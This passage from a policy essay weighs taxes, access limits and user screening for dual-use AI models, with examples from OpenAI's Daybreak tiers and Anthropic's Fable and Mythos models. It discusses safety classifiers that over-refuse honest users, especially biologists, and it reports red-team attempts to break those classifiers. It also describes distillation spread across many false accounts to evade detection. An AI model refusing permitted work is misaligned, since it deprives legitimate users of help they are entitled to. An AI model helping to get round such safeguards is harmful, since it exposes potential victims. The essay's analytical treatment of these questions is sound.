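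Several of these questions match terms in Commey's model. Asking who might misuse an AI model separates opportunistic misusers from sophisticated adversaries, and asking how well society could cope is partly about defence. Tse and colleagues also want developers to compare a new AI model with existing ones, which roughly covers substitutes.

The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat what is lost by withholding a model. Tse and colleagues describe the benefits of openness at length and ask developers to weigh them, but their zones depend on risk. A model could land in the yellow or red zone even if sophisticated adversaries already had an equivalent and thousands of defenders did not. Under Commey's model, release could be the better choice in that situation. The better policy can also differ between equally capable AI models if defenders are ready for only one of them. But a developer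 can apply the zones today, whereas Commey lists six quantities his model needs that nobody has measured, including how long each side takes to find a substitute.

The zones leave much to judgement as well. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall assessment instead of a separate test for each question, so two careful reviewers could place the same model in different zones. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, in which approved security partners tested the model before Z.ai widened access and published the weights. The model's licence also requires organisations with annual revenue above 10 billion dollars to pass a security review before offering it as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This requirement gives Z.ai some control over large cloud companies, but it doesn't cover a criminal running a private copy.

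A staged release also needs a rule for when each stage ends. Commey recommends ending a defender-first window when specific work is complete, such as testing patches and protecting systems, rather than on a calendar date. That rule alone could keep the window open for years while overworked volunteers catch up, so he also wants developers to reconsider when comparable foreign weights appear or the cost of running a model drops sharply. Once sophisticated adversaries have a substitute, withholding restrains only opportunistic misusers and the defenders still waiting for access, and the developer has to judge which group matters more.

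## Should misuse be taxed, or access limited?

Unlike a planner in an economic model, who can choose the best policy directly, a government has to get private companies to follow it, either by charging them for harm or by limiting what they may supply. Economists usually consider a charge first. If every request to a hosted model did 5 cents of expected harm to outsiders, a Pigouvian tax of 5 cents per request would make users count that harm when deciding whether to send a request. But most requests do no harm and a few do a great deal, and a provider that can't distinguish between them has to charge everyone the same.

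### One price for honest and harmful users

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best uniform charge for congested facilities when some people's use causes more trouble than others'. The charge, added to the marginal cost of supply, should equal the average external harm, with each person's harm weighted by how strongly that person responds to price:

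t* = Σ eᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here t* is the best charge, eᵢ is the harm that one unit of use by person i does to others, and sᵢ is how much that person cuts back when the price rises by a dollar.

*Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of lecture notes (Struyven, 2012), derives the formula from a small increase in the charge. Each unit of use that the increase deters spares outsiders e dollars of harm. But society also loses t dollars, because the user valued that unit at t dollars more than it cost to supply. The government should keep raising the charge until the extra harm avoided no longer exceeds the extra value lost.

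Suppose one user in 10,000 does $1 million of harm a year and the others do none, so average harm is $100 per user. If harmful users respond to price as strongly as everyone else, the best charge is $100 a year. If they respond only a tenth as strongly, the best charge falls to about $10, because the charge prevents only a tenth as much harm for each harmless user it drives away.

The next table applies this to a service with a million users, 100 of whom are harmful. One honest user in 1,000 leaves for each extra dollar, and the government returns the revenue to the public.

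| Harmful users' response to price, compared with others' | Best charge per year | Honest users who leave | Harm prevented | Value lost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as strong | $10 | 1% | $0.1 million | $0.05 million |
| The same | $100 | 10% | $10 million | $5 million |
| Three times as strong | $300 | 30% | $90 million | $45 million |

Total harm without a charge is 100 million dollars, and the best possible charge in the first row leaves 99.9 per cent of it in place. Charging 100 dollars there would make things worse, because it would prevent 1 million dollars of harm but cost honest users 5 million. The government should therefore tax less when misusers are insensitive to price.

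Real misusers probably fall into all three rows. A gang that extorts millions from companies would hardly notice 100 dollars a year, while someone with a grudge and little money might give up rather than pay. Charges work best against misuse that needs a huge number of requests. At a tenth of a cent per message, an ordinary user might pay a few dollars a year, but a spammer would pay 10,000 dollars to send 10 million messages.

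The formula also covers users who benefit outsiders, for whom e is negative. Suppose one user in 200 maintains shared software and does 10,000 dollars of good for other people. The benefit averages 50 dollars per user, which lowers the best charge in the second row from 100 dollars to about 50. If the maintainers are mostly volunteers who respond to price three times as strongly as other users, the best charge becomes a subsidy of about 50 dollars.

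Diamond's simple formula assumes that one person's demand doesn't depend on what others do. Struyven describes an example of Diamond's in which it does. One person responds to the price and another dislikes congestion. A charge drives the first away, and the second then uses more because there is less congestion, so the best charge is zero even though each person's use harms the other. Something similar could happen with AI if a charge drove away defenders and made attacks more profitable.

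### Copied weights and the missing sale

Governments collect a charge when somebody buys something or a meter records its use. Running downloaded weights on one's own computer may involve neither a purchase nor a meter. The government could charge the developer for each download, but people can copy the file from one another, so it would count only a fraction of the copies.

Untaxed copies of open models also make a charge on hosted models less effective. If 80 per cent of the harmful users who leave a taxed service switch to an equally capable open model, their departure prevents only 20 per cent of the harm they would have done. The best charge in the second row then falls from 100 dollars to 20. It could fall below zero if the open model refuses fewer requests, because users who switch would then do more harm than before.

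The remaining possibility is to charge the developer once, at release, for all the expected harm from the weights. Suppose publishing a model would bring users 100 million dollars of benefits and cause 30 million of harm, while the developer would gain 10 million. The developer would keep the model closed if charged 30 million, and society would lose a net gain of 80 million. A Pigouvian tax works well when the seller collects most of the benefit from a sale, but a developer that gives its model away collects only a small part. The government would have to subsidise the benefits as well as tax the harm, which would require measuring both.

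### Prices and quantities

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked when a regulator should set a price and when it should set a quantity. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because for every price there is a quantity that gives the same result. Finding the right price also takes the same information as finding the right quantity. Weitzman thought economists' general preference for prices had little basis in theory, and pointed out that large companies almost never use prices to run their own departments.

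One of his examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply some planes is inefficient, because some airlines can spare planes more cheaply than others. But offering a price per flight is riskier, because nobody knows how many planes the airlines will send, and too few would be disastrous.

The general comparison is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²),

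where Δ is the expected advantage of a price over a fixed quantity. Let q be the amount of restriction, such as the number of accounts that a provider cuts off from advanced help with hacking. B(q) is the harm this prevents and C(q) is the value of the honest work it stops. C″ is how fast the cost of one more restriction rises as q grows. B″ is negative, and its size is how fast the harm prevented by one more restriction falls. The variance σ² measures how wrong the regulator may be about the cost of one more restriction. A price is better if C″ is larger than the size of B″, and a limit is better if it is smaller.

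Suppose the regulator's best guess is that the provider should cut off 50,000 accounts, but the cost per cut-off is equally likely to be 20 dollars higher or lower than expected. Under a limit, the provider cuts off 50,000 accounts either way. Under a charge, it pays for each risky account it leaves open, so it cuts off accounts until cutting off another would cost more than the charge.

| | Harm changes steeply (B″ = −4, C″ = 1) | Cost rises steeply (B″ = −1, C″ = 4) |
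|---|---|---|
| Ideal cut-offs if costs are high or low | 46,000 or 54,000 | 46,000 or 54,000 |
| Cut-offs under a limit | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Cut-offs under a charge | 30,000 or 70,000 | 45,000 or 55,000 |
| Expected loss from using a limit | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss from using a charge | $640,000 | $2,500 |
| **Advantage of a charge (Δ)** | **−$600,000** | **$37,500** |

B″ and C″ are in dollars per account for each additional thousand accounts. In the first column, the provider's costs rise slowly, so a 20-dollar surprise changes its decision about 20,000 accounts. In the second column, the same surprise changes its decision about only 5,000 accounts, and in the right direction.

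The better instrument therefore depends on the case. *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models* (Jensen and Vestergaard, 2003) found that taxes are likely to work better than tradable quotas in some fisheries for schooling fish, where marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, but that this result might not apply to fisheries where boats must search for their catch.

Limiting access to AI looks better than taxing misuse where slightly wider access could sharply increase harm. The clearest case is help with engineering a virus, because a few more people capable of it could mean an epidemic. With ordinary fraud, each additional swindler probably does about as much damage as the last, so it matters less if a tax results in the wrong number of them. This favors a tax only if swindlers respond to it.

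A charge looks better than a cap when the harm from restricting access rises steeply as the restriction tightens. Cutting off people who are just curious about hacking does little harm, but a rigid cap might also shut out a hospital that is under cyberattack. With a charge, the hospital could pay and get help at once. However, a volunteer with an equally urgent need might not have the money, so what people will pay is a poor guide to the value of their defensive work.

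Weitzman assumes that the regulator's errors about the costs and benefits of restriction are unrelated. For a dual-use model they are probably positively correlated, because a model that turns out more capable than expected is both more costly to restrict and more dangerous to leave open. A charge would then lead the provider to restrict least when restriction was most valuable, which is another argument for a limit.

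### What would the government limit?

A regulator could limit the number of users, the capabilities they get or the release itself. Project Glasswing, for example, limited the number of users. Such a cap doesn't ensure that the right people get access, so its effectiveness depends on how well the provider can vet them. A limit on capabilities might let everyone use a hosted model but block help with building exploits.

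A limit is easier to enforce when an inspector can check it. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, where measuring how much pollution seeps into the ground is hard, but seeing whether a mine has installed the required equipment is fairly easy. Misuse is also hard to measure. An inspector may never learn how many frauds a model assisted, but can test whether the provider blocks certain requests.

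For open weights, the main thing to limit is the release itself, which either happens or doesn't. Weitzman warns that some quantities may be impossible to reach with a price when costs and benefits don't change smoothly. This applies to published weights, since no charge will keep the number of copies at exactly 1,000. His formula compares small adjustments, so it is a better guide to hosted access than to publication.

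### An optimistic developer

In Weitzman's model, the regulator knows less than the company about the company's costs. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, instead assume that nobody knows how harmful an AI model will be and that the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. The developer can first offer the model to a limited group, which they call beta testing, and then expand access or withdraw the model depending on the results.

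A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a tax compares with a limit on access. A model is worth 50 dollars per period to each of a million users, and the developer charges that price. The regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case each user would do 1,000 dollars of harm to others per period. It therefore expects 100 dollars of harm per user per period. The developer thinks the chance is 2 per cent, so it expects 20 dollars.

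A larger test is more likely to reveal the truth. Suppose the chance of learning it is √s, where s is the share of users who take part, so testing a quarter of the users gives a 50 per cent chance. The expected gain in millions of dollars, by the regulator's estimate, is 45√s − 50s. The first term comes from the 90 per cent chance that a successful test clears the model for everyone in the second period. The second is the expected net loss during the test. The expected gain is greatest when 20.25 per cent of users take part.

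| Rule | Users in the first period |
|---|---|
| No regulation | 1,000,000 |
| Charge for realised harm, if the developer shares the regulator's estimate | 202,500 |
| Charge for realised harm, if the developer is optimistic | 1,000,000 |
| Charge for the harm the regulator expects, if the developer is optimistic | 240,100 |
| Limit on the number of testers | 202,500 |

A charge for realised harm makes the developer pay for the damage that occurs. A developer that shares the regulator's estimate of that harm will choose the same test as the regulator. But an optimistic developer expects to pay only 20 dollars per user while earning 50, so it releases the model to everyone.

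A charge set in advance at the regulator's estimate does better. The developer has to pay 100 dollars for each user, so it runs a test instead of a full release. But it still tests on too many people, because it is more confident than the regulator that the model will pass the test and go on to a profitable second period. To correct this, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that if the regulator asked, the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to get a lower tax.

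A limit works without that information. The regulator allows 202,500 testers, and any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will use the full quota. After the test, the regulator approves the AI model or orders the developer to withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this two-stage policy reaches the best outcome in their economic model, whereas a tax at a fixed rate per user generally doesn't. A more complicated tax could match the policy by confiscating the developer's revenue whenever the developer chose the wrong number of users, but such a tax would effectively be a limit.

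The "best outcome" here means best by the regulator's estimate. If the developer's estimate of 2 per cent is correct, holding back the other 797,500 users in the first period costs society about 24 million dollars. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charges for realised harm work well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators and the two sides mostly agree. So a government that is less competent than the companies it oversees should be slower to adopt the paper's result.

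Guerreiro and colleagues compare the two-stage policy to the regulatory sandboxes that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted since Britain's began in 2015. The European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes, while the United States relies more on lawsuits after harm occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of a developer choosing to run a limited test. But Anthropic picked organisations that defend important software. Their use of a model can show how well it finds flaws but not what swindlers would do with it, so a test for misuse has to include some people whose intentions nobody has checked.

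### When the test is the release

The two-stage policy works only if the developer can take the model back. If the 202,500 testers downloaded the weights, the test would amount to a full release.

Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period no longer counts. The regulator then allows a release only if the expected benefits at least equal the expected harm. In the example, the benefit of 50 dollars per user is less than the expected harm of 100 dollars, so the regulator would forbid the release and learn nothing.

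That is too pessimistic for AI, because a developer can test a model through hosted access before publishing the weights. But a test result that justifies wider hosting may not justify publication. Suppose an encouraging test leaves a 6 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and a year of full hosted use would show whether it is. Expected harm is 60 dollars per user per year, compared with 50 dollars of benefit. Hosting therefore has an expected loss of 10 dollars per user in the first year, but an expected gain of 47 dollars in each of the next two, because the provider withdraws the model if it proves dangerous. The expected gain over the three years is 84 dollars per user. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so publication has an expected loss of 30 dollars per user over the same period. The regulator should therefore approve wider hosting but refuse publication, even with the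 same evidence.

Charges for realised harm also lose much of their effect once a model's weights are published, because the developer can't reduce future charges by withdrawing the model. They can still deter a developer from publishing if it expects the harm and has the money to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider charges capped at a developer's sales revenue. Under that cap, a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing else would owe nothing.

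### A case for prices

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about taxes and bans. In his model, scientists choose which of two rival technologies to improve. Either may prove harmful, and people discover harm only by using the technology. Under some assumptions about research, taxing both technologies at their expected harm produces the best outcome.

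Gans then supposes that the government can act only against demonstrated harm. Making people liable for realised harm still does at least as well as a tax, and a tax does at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on research does worst. He finds that liability has an advantage over the tax because people who might have to pay later take possible harm into account even if it hasn't been demonstrated.

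The case against bans is that they discourage scientists from improving a technology. Suppose a technology brings $10 of benefit and $15 of harm, and one more advance would raise the benefit to $20. A $15 tax keeps people from using the present version, but scientists can still profit by developing the better one, which would bring a net gain of $5. If the government bans the technology permanently, scientists have no reason to develop the better version.

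Gans also shows that a tax on known harm can push people towards the rival technology, whose harm is unknown and therefore untaxed. In some cases the government should tax the known harm at less than its full amount, or even subsidise the technology that causes it. This matters for AI because the provider of a hosted model can observe and report misuse, while nobody keeps records for private copies. A tax based on reported misuse would fall on the providers that look for it, and would push some users towards models that no one monitors.

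Gans disagrees with Guerreiro and colleagues partly because they start from different assumptions. In Gans's model everyone has the same estimate of the risk, so it leaves out the optimistic developer who underestimates its future bill. Sectors can also switch technologies freely between periods. Gans leaves irreversible adoption for future work, so his ranking doesn't settle what to do about published weights.

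The case for prices also depends on harm being moderate and not growing as the technology improves. If the harm in the example were 25 dollars, even the better version would do more harm than good. Gans agrees that very large harms strengthen the case for a ban. If harm grew in proportion to benefit, the advance would double both and turn a loss of 5 dollars into a loss of 10. A model that gets better at finding software flaws probably becomes more harmful in the wrong hands as well as more useful. Fraud may fit his assumptions better, since a model can improve at chemistry or accounting without making fraudulent letters much more convincing.

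### Taxing tokens

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research on a surcharge on the tokens that users buy. At a 10 per cent rate, a provider that bills a customer 1 dollar would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud companies would check the token counts that providers report. If that failed, the government would apply a standard rate for the type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the provider's systems. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved the first two steps, so for now the tax would depend on inspections.

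The proposed token tax is meant to address lost government revenue, falling living standards and inequality between countries, so it is unfair to fault it for not stopping crime. But using it against misuse would raise several problems. The tax depends on the length of a text, not its danger, so a long novel would be taxed more than a short recipe for a poison. The proposal also exempts AI services that one business sells to another, and companies below a revenue threshold.

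A percentage tax on tokens would also add the most to the price of the most expensive models. In the British government's tests on a simulated company network, a 10 per cent tax would have added about $8.50 to the cost of a long run with the Anthropic models and 12 cents to one with the open model V4-Pro. An attacker would have slightly more reason to choose the open model, and would pay no tax if they ran it on their own machines.

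Irwin and colleagues describe self-hosted models as a core problem for their plan, and suggest monitoring advanced chips and keeping an international register of them. This could help with the largest open models, which need dozens of chips, but wouldn't cover the image models that people run on laptops to make sexual pictures of acquaintances. Another option is to tax computing itself, which they think may be easier to audit. But the tax would fall as models became more efficient, so an attacker would pay half as much if a new version needed half as many calculations to produce the same attack.

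Most political proposals for AI taxes have aims other than reducing misuse. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several from the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use. None of these measures would cost misusers more than honest users.

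Taxes do have a political advantage in the United States, where Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other laws can need 60 votes in the Senate. Faivre and Cen also argue that a tax can fund oversight as well as change behaviour, and funding may be the better reason to tax AI where misuse is the concern. A 10 per cent charge on the 35.1-billion-dollar market that Nagle and Yue assumed for 2025 would raise up to 3.5 billion dollars a year, though exempting sales between businesses would reduce that considerably. Even a tenth of that maximum would be ten times the 35 million dollars in credits that Anthropic has promised for open-source security. The government could use the money to pay maintainers to repair flaws that criminals with untaxed models would otherwise exploit.

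## Can providers tell harmful users from harmless ones?

A charge on every request falls mostly on honest people because the provider can't tell who means harm. If it could, it would help the maintainer and refuse the extortionist, and it wouldn't need a tax. Economists call this a problem of private information. Users know their own intentions, and criminals have good reason to lie about theirs. Screening is any way of sorting users by intent or trustworthiness when the provider can't observe these directly.

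### Why prices don't reveal intent

Companies often get customers to sort themselves by offering a menu of plans. Suppose an AI company has casual users, who would pay up to 15 dollars a month for a basic plan and 20 for a professional one, and programmers, who would pay up to 20 and 100. The company can't tell them apart, so it offers both plans to everyone, at 15 and 90 dollars. Upgrading costs 75 dollars. It is worth 5 dollars to a casual user and 80 to a programmer, so each picks the plan the company designed for them.

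The menu works because the people who value the service more also value the upgrade more. Harmful and harmless users don't differ in this regular way. A volunteer maintainer might pay up to 200 dollars a month for advanced help with hacking, while an extortionist expects to make 20,000 dollars from it. The extortionist will pay any price the maintainer will, and raising the price to 300 dollars drives away only the maintainer. Willingness to pay a high price isn't a sign of guilt either, because a security company might value the same help at 50,000 dollars. The extortionist can also subscribe to the same plan as an honest user and describe the same job.

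### What costs a misuser more

A requirement separates honest users from misusers if only the honest ones find it worth meeting. If v is what access is worth to someone and c is what it costs them to meet the requirement, the provider needs

c(honest) < v(honest) and c(misuser) > v(misuser).

A price fails to separate the maintainer from the extortionist because both pay the same amount. In the example, the requirement must cost the maintainer less than 200 dollars and the extortionist more than 20,000 dollars.

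Checking credentials can come close to separating harmful users from harmless ones. A real security company already has a registration, clients and staff with a professional history, so it can send proof in an hour. An extortionist has to set up a front company, which might cost him 8,000 dollars. That isn't enough to stop him, but a check that ties the account to a real person also exposes him to punishment. If he faces a 5 per cent chance of a conviction that he would pay 300,000 dollars to avoid, his expected cost rises by 15,000 dollars to 23,000, which is enough to deter him. If he lives in a country that won't prosecute him, or uses someone else's identity, he doesn't face the extra 15,000 and applies anyway.

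A record of good conduct also helps providers tell harmful users from harmless ones, because honest users build one through ordinary work, while a misuser has to spend months pretending. Users who misbehave lose that record, so a provider can start with limited access and extend it to people who have behaved well. This gives little protection against someone patient enough to wait for the chance to commit a single large crime.

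Providers could also screen users by making them wait for access. In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that ordeals, such as long queues and tedious forms, can help welfare programmes reach the right people, because those who don't really need the aid give up. Nobody gains the time an applicant loses, so an ordeal is worthwhile only if it sorts people well. A month's wait would hurt an attacker who wants to exploit a newly published flaw before people install the patch, and would hardly affect a researcher studying old code. But access a month later would have been useless to Hugging Face, which needed help on the weekend of its break-in, and the wait would not trouble a foreign intelligence service. Delay therefore separates urgent users from patient ones, and both groups include honest people. Defenders can avoid part of the problem by applying before they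 need access.

### Ten malicious applicants in a million

Even a very accurate check makes many mistakes when few applicants are malicious. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply and 10 are malicious. A check that catches 99 per cent of malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will catch all 10 or nearly all, but it will also flag about 10,000 honest people. A flagged applicant therefore has only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being malicious.

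If a second check on the flagged applicants is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, only about 100 honest people remain flagged, along with nearly all the malicious ones. But a second reviewer who reads the same application form will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. Reviewing 10,000 cases individually, at half an hour each, would also keep one person busy for nearly three years.

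The 99 per cent figure is generous, too, because a passport check confirms identity, not intent. But malicious people may be more common among applicants for advanced hacking tools than among users in general, which would make each flag more likely to be correct.

### How strict should the check be?

Let π be the share of applicants who are malicious, H the harm that one of them would do with access, and V the value lost when the provider refuses an honest one. Take a group of applicants with the same suspicious feature, such as an employer nobody can trace. Suppose a share a of malicious applicants have the feature, and a share b of honest ones. Refusing everyone in the group prevents πaH of harm per applicant and costs (1 − π)bV. Refusal is worthwhile if the first is larger, which means

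a/b > (1 − π)/π × V/H.

The left side is how many times more common the feature is among malicious applicants than among harmless ones. With 10 malicious applicants in a million, the first factor on the right is about 100,000. If V is 1,000 dollars and H is 2 million dollars, the feature must be more than 50 times as common among malicious applicants to justify a refusal.

The next table compares three settings of an imaginary check, with V still at 1,000 dollars.

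| Setting | Malicious applicants caught | Honest applicants refused | Net gain if H is $2 million | Net gain if H is $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 of 10 | 100 | $9.9 million | $99.9 million |
| Medium | 9 of 10 | 2,000 | $16 million | $178 million |
| Strict | 9.9 of 10 | 10,000 | $9.8 million | $188 million |

When H is 2 million dollars, the strict setting is better than no check but the worst of the three settings. It prevents 1.8 million dollars more harm than the medium setting but costs honest applicants 8 million more. When H is 20 million dollars, the strict setting is best.

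H should count only the harm that access adds, so it is smaller if a refused applicant can download an open model that provides most of the same help. V should include what outsiders lose, such as the repairs a volunteer would have made to shared software. A provider can reduce V by giving flagged applicants a weaker model instead of nothing.

Screening can fail altogether for the most dangerous capabilities. If each of the ten malicious applicants would do 10 billion dollars of harm with access, and screening has a 1 per cent chance of missing each one, the expected harm is 1 billion dollars. That is slightly more than the 990 million dollars that access is worth to all the honest people who pass. The provider should then refuse everyone, or accept only a few people it can examine much more closely.

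### Who is asking?

Providers also have to judge individual requests, and they often can't tell from the text alone whether a request is safe to answer. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, and so does someone who wants to help a virus escape the immune system. A model trained to judge by context can rely only on the user's own account, which is easy to invent. A misuser can also split a plainly harmful question into several that look harmless.

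Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers into categories and deciding what check, if any, each one requires. In biology, basic knowledge might need no check, instructions for gene editing might need proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins might need a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than 2 dollars per user. It can't detect malice, but it leaves a record for investigators and may deter people who would rather stay anonymous.

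Verification can only help honest users where a provider currently refuses everyone, since they can either get verified or accept the refusal. It adds a burden where the provider currently answers everyone. Wybitul estimates that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of requests to a general-purpose model. But it would affect nearly all of a virologist's requests, so the overall figure is a poor measure of the burden on the people affected. The paper's title is also too strong, since nobody has tested the scheme and a certificate shows training rather than good intentions.

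Any such scheme depends on hosted access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, uses the title phrase to mean letting people use a model without being able to copy, alter or rebuild it. He points out that a developer can't find an amount of information to release that allows only good uses. Microsoft researchers tried a partial release with their chatbot DialoGPT. They feared it would be offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could produce no text unless they found a replacement for the missing code, which gave them full use of the model. Hosted access avoids this all-or-nothing choice.

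### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI introduced a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The programme's successor, Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary access, Blue and Red. The table combines the current rules from OpenAI's help page with results from its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

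| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Intended work | Writing and reviewing secure code | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking patches | Authorised test attacks, research into new flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
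| Advanced hacking requests completed in August | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

The last row comes from OpenAI's own test, which used GPT-5.6 Sol for the first two columns and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for the third.

An individual applying for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the company Persona runs the check, which covers a government identity document and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Organisations may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the model. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract can't guarantee access. This fits the theory, because criminals can also pay.

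Approved users still face some limits. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack on a published flaw, while the version for vetted defenders wrote it. The vetted version then refused to try the attack on a live website. The most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built a tool to do this and ran it on a test service. Even a perfect identity check wouldn't show whether a user has permission to attack a particular website.

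OpenAI's published results mostly concern what approved users can do. The 95 per cent figure shows that the specialised model rarely refuses their requests, but it doesn't show that the vetting keeps criminals out. OpenAI's announcements from April, May and August don't include how many applicants it refused or how many approved users later misused their access. Both numbers are needed to judge how strict the checks should be. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

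There is evidence that providers make mistakes, but less evidence of how often. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the identity check and being refused anyway. Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted the same person immediately. OpenAI also apologises on its troubleshooting page for a technical fault in the verification process. It removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

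### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking, to a small group of defenders. Both cost the same per token, so price does not separate harmful users from harmless ones. When Fable's safety classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A false alarm therefore harms an honest user less than a refusal would.

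Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and admitted that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious. Even that rate can produce many false alarms. If one session in 100,000 were malicious and 5 per cent triggered the classifiers, about 5,000 honest sessions would be affected for every malicious one. Biologists were affected most, because at first Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model.

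There is better evidence that the safeguards stop determined misusers than that identity checks do, because outsiders have tried to break the safeguards. Testers paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses and found no general way around the classifiers, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing all such methods is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch people before they succeed.

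In September Anthropic replaced the pair with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with different safeguards (Thurrott, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*). According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the new safeguards would step in 85 per cent less often on medical and biological questions, and about 60 per cent less often on cybersecurity for some users. This is a large gain for honest users if the classifiers became more accurate. If Anthropic only made them more lenient, some of that gain comes with more risk to potential victims. We can't tell from the percentages alone which of these happened.

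eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but only certain American organisations can use it. Anthropic's June plans for biology nearly matched Wybitul's categories. Selected researchers would get Fable 5 with its safeguards on hacking but not those on biology and chemistry. The June announcement describes the kinds of organisation that qualify, such as infrastructure providers and life-science institutions, but doesn't list the checks they must pass.

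### Many accounts, one user

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. In distillation, a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Each question may be harmless, and the developer loses out only because there are so many. Third parties can also be harmed if the copy inherits dangerous skills and its owner releases it without safeguards. Anthropic says it has found large-scale distillation attempts, and Fable's classifiers also screen for them.

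Limiting how much each account can use a model encourages people to open more accounts, some under false names. Identity checks make this more expensive but not impossible. If a false account costs 50 dollars and survives for 100 requests before the provider closes it, it adds 50 cents to each request. A company that needs a million answers for distillation then pays an extra 500,000 dollars, while a swindler who needs ten answers needs only one account. If each account survives for 10,000 requests, the company's extra cost falls to 5,000 dollars. Detecting false accounts quickly therefore matters as much as checking identity strictly when accounts are opened, and both measures work better against distillation than against small crimes.

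A criminal can also take over an account that has already passed the check and benefit from its owner's good record. This is why OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak to sign in with a physical key, which is much harder to steal over the internet than a password.

### The price of visibility

To catch misuse spread over many requests, providers have to keep records of those requests. Anthropic stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it logs every time an employee looks at the data and won't use the data for training. OpenAI may restrict its most permissive models for customers who don't want it to keep their data.

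These records contain sensitive material even when nobody is doing anything wrong. A bank that asks a model to search its payment system for flaws gives the provider information that could help someone rob it. Identity checks make a leak more dangerous because it would reveal who asked as well as what they asked. Wybitul recommends monitoring tools that summarise use without exposing individual conversations. Customers who need to keep all their data on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with its stolen credentials, will still prefer open weights.

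### Who decides who counts as a defender?

People who work for large organisations in rich countries are the easiest to verify. A student, a volunteer maintainer or a scientist whose country issues no biosafety certificates may be just as trustworthy but have no credentials to prove it. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI's August announcement described both tiers as open to approved individuals. Exclusion from Red matters because Blue hardly raised the completion rate in OpenAI's test of advanced requests. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that Blue's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

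Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who can't get the usual documents. That would help, but the provider would pay for the expensive reviews, while the benefits of a volunteer's repairs go mostly to strangers. A provider that follows its own interests will therefore tend to refuse too many small applicants. It may also be too lenient with large customers, since it keeps their fees while others bear most of the harm they might do. Competition somewhat reduces the over-refusal of small applicants. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that Claude's interventions were one reason his customers wanted to rely on it less. But some of those customers may move to a model with no safeguards.

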